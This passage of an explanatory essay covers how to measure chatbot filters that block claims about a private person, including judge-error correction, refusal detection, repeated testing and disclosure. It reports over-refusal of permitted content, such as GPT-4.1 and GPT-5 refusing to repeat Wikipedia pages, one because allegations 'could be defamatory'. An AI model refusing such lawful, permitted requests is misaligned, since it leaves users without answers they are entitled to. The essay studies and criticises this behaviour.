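Hundreds of thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so researchers often use a language model to judge them. The judge makes the same kinds of mistakes as a filter. Suppose 1% of the answers about Berg repeat the claim. The judge flags 90% of these, but it also flags 3% of the other answers, mostly denials. The measured leak rate is then almost 3.9%, nearly four times the true figure.

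Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an old correction from medical statistics. People label a sample of answers by hand to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction, and then calculate

corrected rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

where d is the share of real leaks that the judge detects and f the share of harmless answers it flags. For Berg, (3.87% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%) gives 1%, the true rate.

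The accuracy of the correction depends on the hand-labelled sample. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a judge that made far more mistakes, testers needed about 200 labelled answers to narrow the result to a range of ten percentage points. That range may be narrow enough to compare two chatbots' general accuracy, but it is too wide to measure a leak rate of 1%. Even with 1,000 hand-labelled harmless answers, uncertainty about f alone would give the estimate for Berg a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points in either direction. When leaks are rare, it is better to have a person read every answer the judge flags. The judge would flag about 39 of 1,000 answers, and nine of those would be real leaks. Checking a sample of the unflagged answers would show roughly how many leaks the judge misses.

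Testers should check the judge's accuracy separately on the blocked and unblocked systems. A judge that grades ordinary answers accurately may misgrade the gibberish and odd refusals that some unlearned models produce. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one set of error rates fits every model, and adds that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

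Detecting refusals is easier than judging meaning, but it has the same problem. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, detected refusals with a list of stock phrases and a language model. In a check of 500 samples, 94% of the replies they marked as refusals really were refusals, and they found 91% of all refusals. Half of those samples were harmful prompts, which models often refuse. Refusals might be much rarer in a test of harmless questions about Berg, and if so, a larger share of the replies marked as refusals would be mistakes.

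### Testing again after updates

A system's refusal rate can change within weeks, so a single measurement can go out of date. Dai and colleagues repeated their test about every two weeks in the summer of 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. OpenAI had not announced a change, and GPT-5 showed no such increase.

Any such change may be partly due to chance. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 repeated 173 pages (5.6%) in some tests and refused to repeat them in others. When refusals of pages about abortion also rose, the researchers sent some of the requests another 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused the page on the history of abortion all 100 times and never refused an unrelated control page on skilled workers. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular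 tests. Someone who tests a question about Berg only once after each update could therefore easily mistake chance for a repair.

The company should therefore ask every important question several times and reuse some questions from one test to the next, so that the results are comparable. It also needs new questions, because developers may train later models on the old ones. Pu and colleagues generate new questions automatically by training a small model to imitate a chatbot's refusals, finding the words that trigger those refusals, and having a language model write harmless prompts around those words. A company could use the same method to look for harmless questions about Berg that its block has started to suppress. Because the method searches for failures, its results can't show how often ordinary users encounter them.

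### Weighing the person against everyone else

Measurements can show what trade-off a choice implies, but they can't determine how many lost answers are worth one prevented accusation. The filter that checks 1,000 conversations about Berg lets five claims through and blocks 45 permitted conversations. If a looser setting would let 11 claims through and block nine permitted conversations, the stricter setting stops six more claims but blocks 36 more permitted conversations. A company that chooses the stricter setting therefore treats one accusation as at least as bad as six lost answers.

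There is a good case for such a choice. If a chatbot falsely says that Berg was convicted of a crime, she could lose a job and may never learn why. A reader who gets no answer usually loses only a few minutes and can look elsewhere. Berg also did not choose to be involved, whereas the company chose to release the chatbot and profits from it. If she is a private person, the public has little need for most of the missing facts.

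The first argument for protecting readers and namesakes is that no one speaks for them. Berg can complain about an accusation, but a botanist called Anna Berg is unlikely to find out that a chatbot has stopped mentioning her work. A company that responds to complaints will therefore hear mostly about leaks and keep making its filters stricter. Some lost answers also do real damage, as when a user asks about the broker Anna Berg before investing with her and isn't told about her fraud conviction. Each block's losses are small, but if 10,000 people each had a block like Berg's, users would lose 450,000 permitted conversations.

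Legal risk pushes companies in the same direction. GPT-5 refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on the "Weinstein effect", which names people accused of sexual misconduct, because the allegations "could be defamatory". Dai and colleagues doubt that repeating Wikipedia exposes OpenAI to much liability. They connect such refusals with what legal scholars call collateral censorship, in which a company suppresses other people's lawful speech to protect itself.

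A single weighted score can also justify removing every answer about the botanist if enough other people benefit. A limit on lost answers for each group prevents this. For example, the company could rule out any setting that removes more than 5% of the answers about namesakes, then choose the remaining setting with the fewest leaks. For a false claim, the limit on lost corrections should be close to zero, because both Berg and her readers want the corrections. If a court has barred the claim, the company may not be able to accept more leaks in exchange for fewer lost answers, but it can still choose the block that loses the fewest answers at the required leak rate.

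### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders can question a chatbot and read its replies, but they usually can't see what it would have answered without the block, how many conversations mention Berg, or when the company changed a filter. So they can find individual failures but can't calculate most of the rates above.

| What outsiders need | What it would allow | Why full publication could do harm |
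|---|---|---|
| A notice that a block stopped or changed an answer | Telling a block from missing knowledge | It may reveal a private fact |
| The number of blocks, and of conversations that name the person | Calculating how many blocks are right | Figures for one person may show that she asked for a block |
| The kind of block, its rule and its settings | Telling entity-level from claim-level blocking, and comparing settings | The rule may repeat the claim and help people evade it |
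| Access to the same system without the block | Measuring what the block removes | It would produce the claim again |
| Dates of changes to the model and its filters | Linking a change in the results to an update | Little, if the company leaves out the names |

A company could publish totals over many people, with the collateral rate for each group and the number of tests behind it. It could give the details of individual blocks, and access to the unblocked system, only to auditors bound to secrecy. People who find that a chatbot no longer mentions them should also be able to ask whether a block is the cause, even if someone else requested the block.

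A company could avoid most of the privacy problem in testing filters by adding a block for an invented person, using the same tools and settings as for real people. Auditors could then test how the filter handles denials, namesakes and paraphrases, and publish every result. This method would be less informative about unlearning, because the model would first have to learn something about the invented person.

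Independent tests also cost money. Dai and colleagues paid about $55 for each round with GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 with GPT-5. They estimated that weekly rounds with those two models and DeepSeek would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that repeating the requests often enough to measure chance variation could raise this a hundredfold. Most of the money went on having the models repeat long articles. Short questions about one accountant would cost far less, but an auditor checking how a company treats thousands of blocked people would pay a similar amount.
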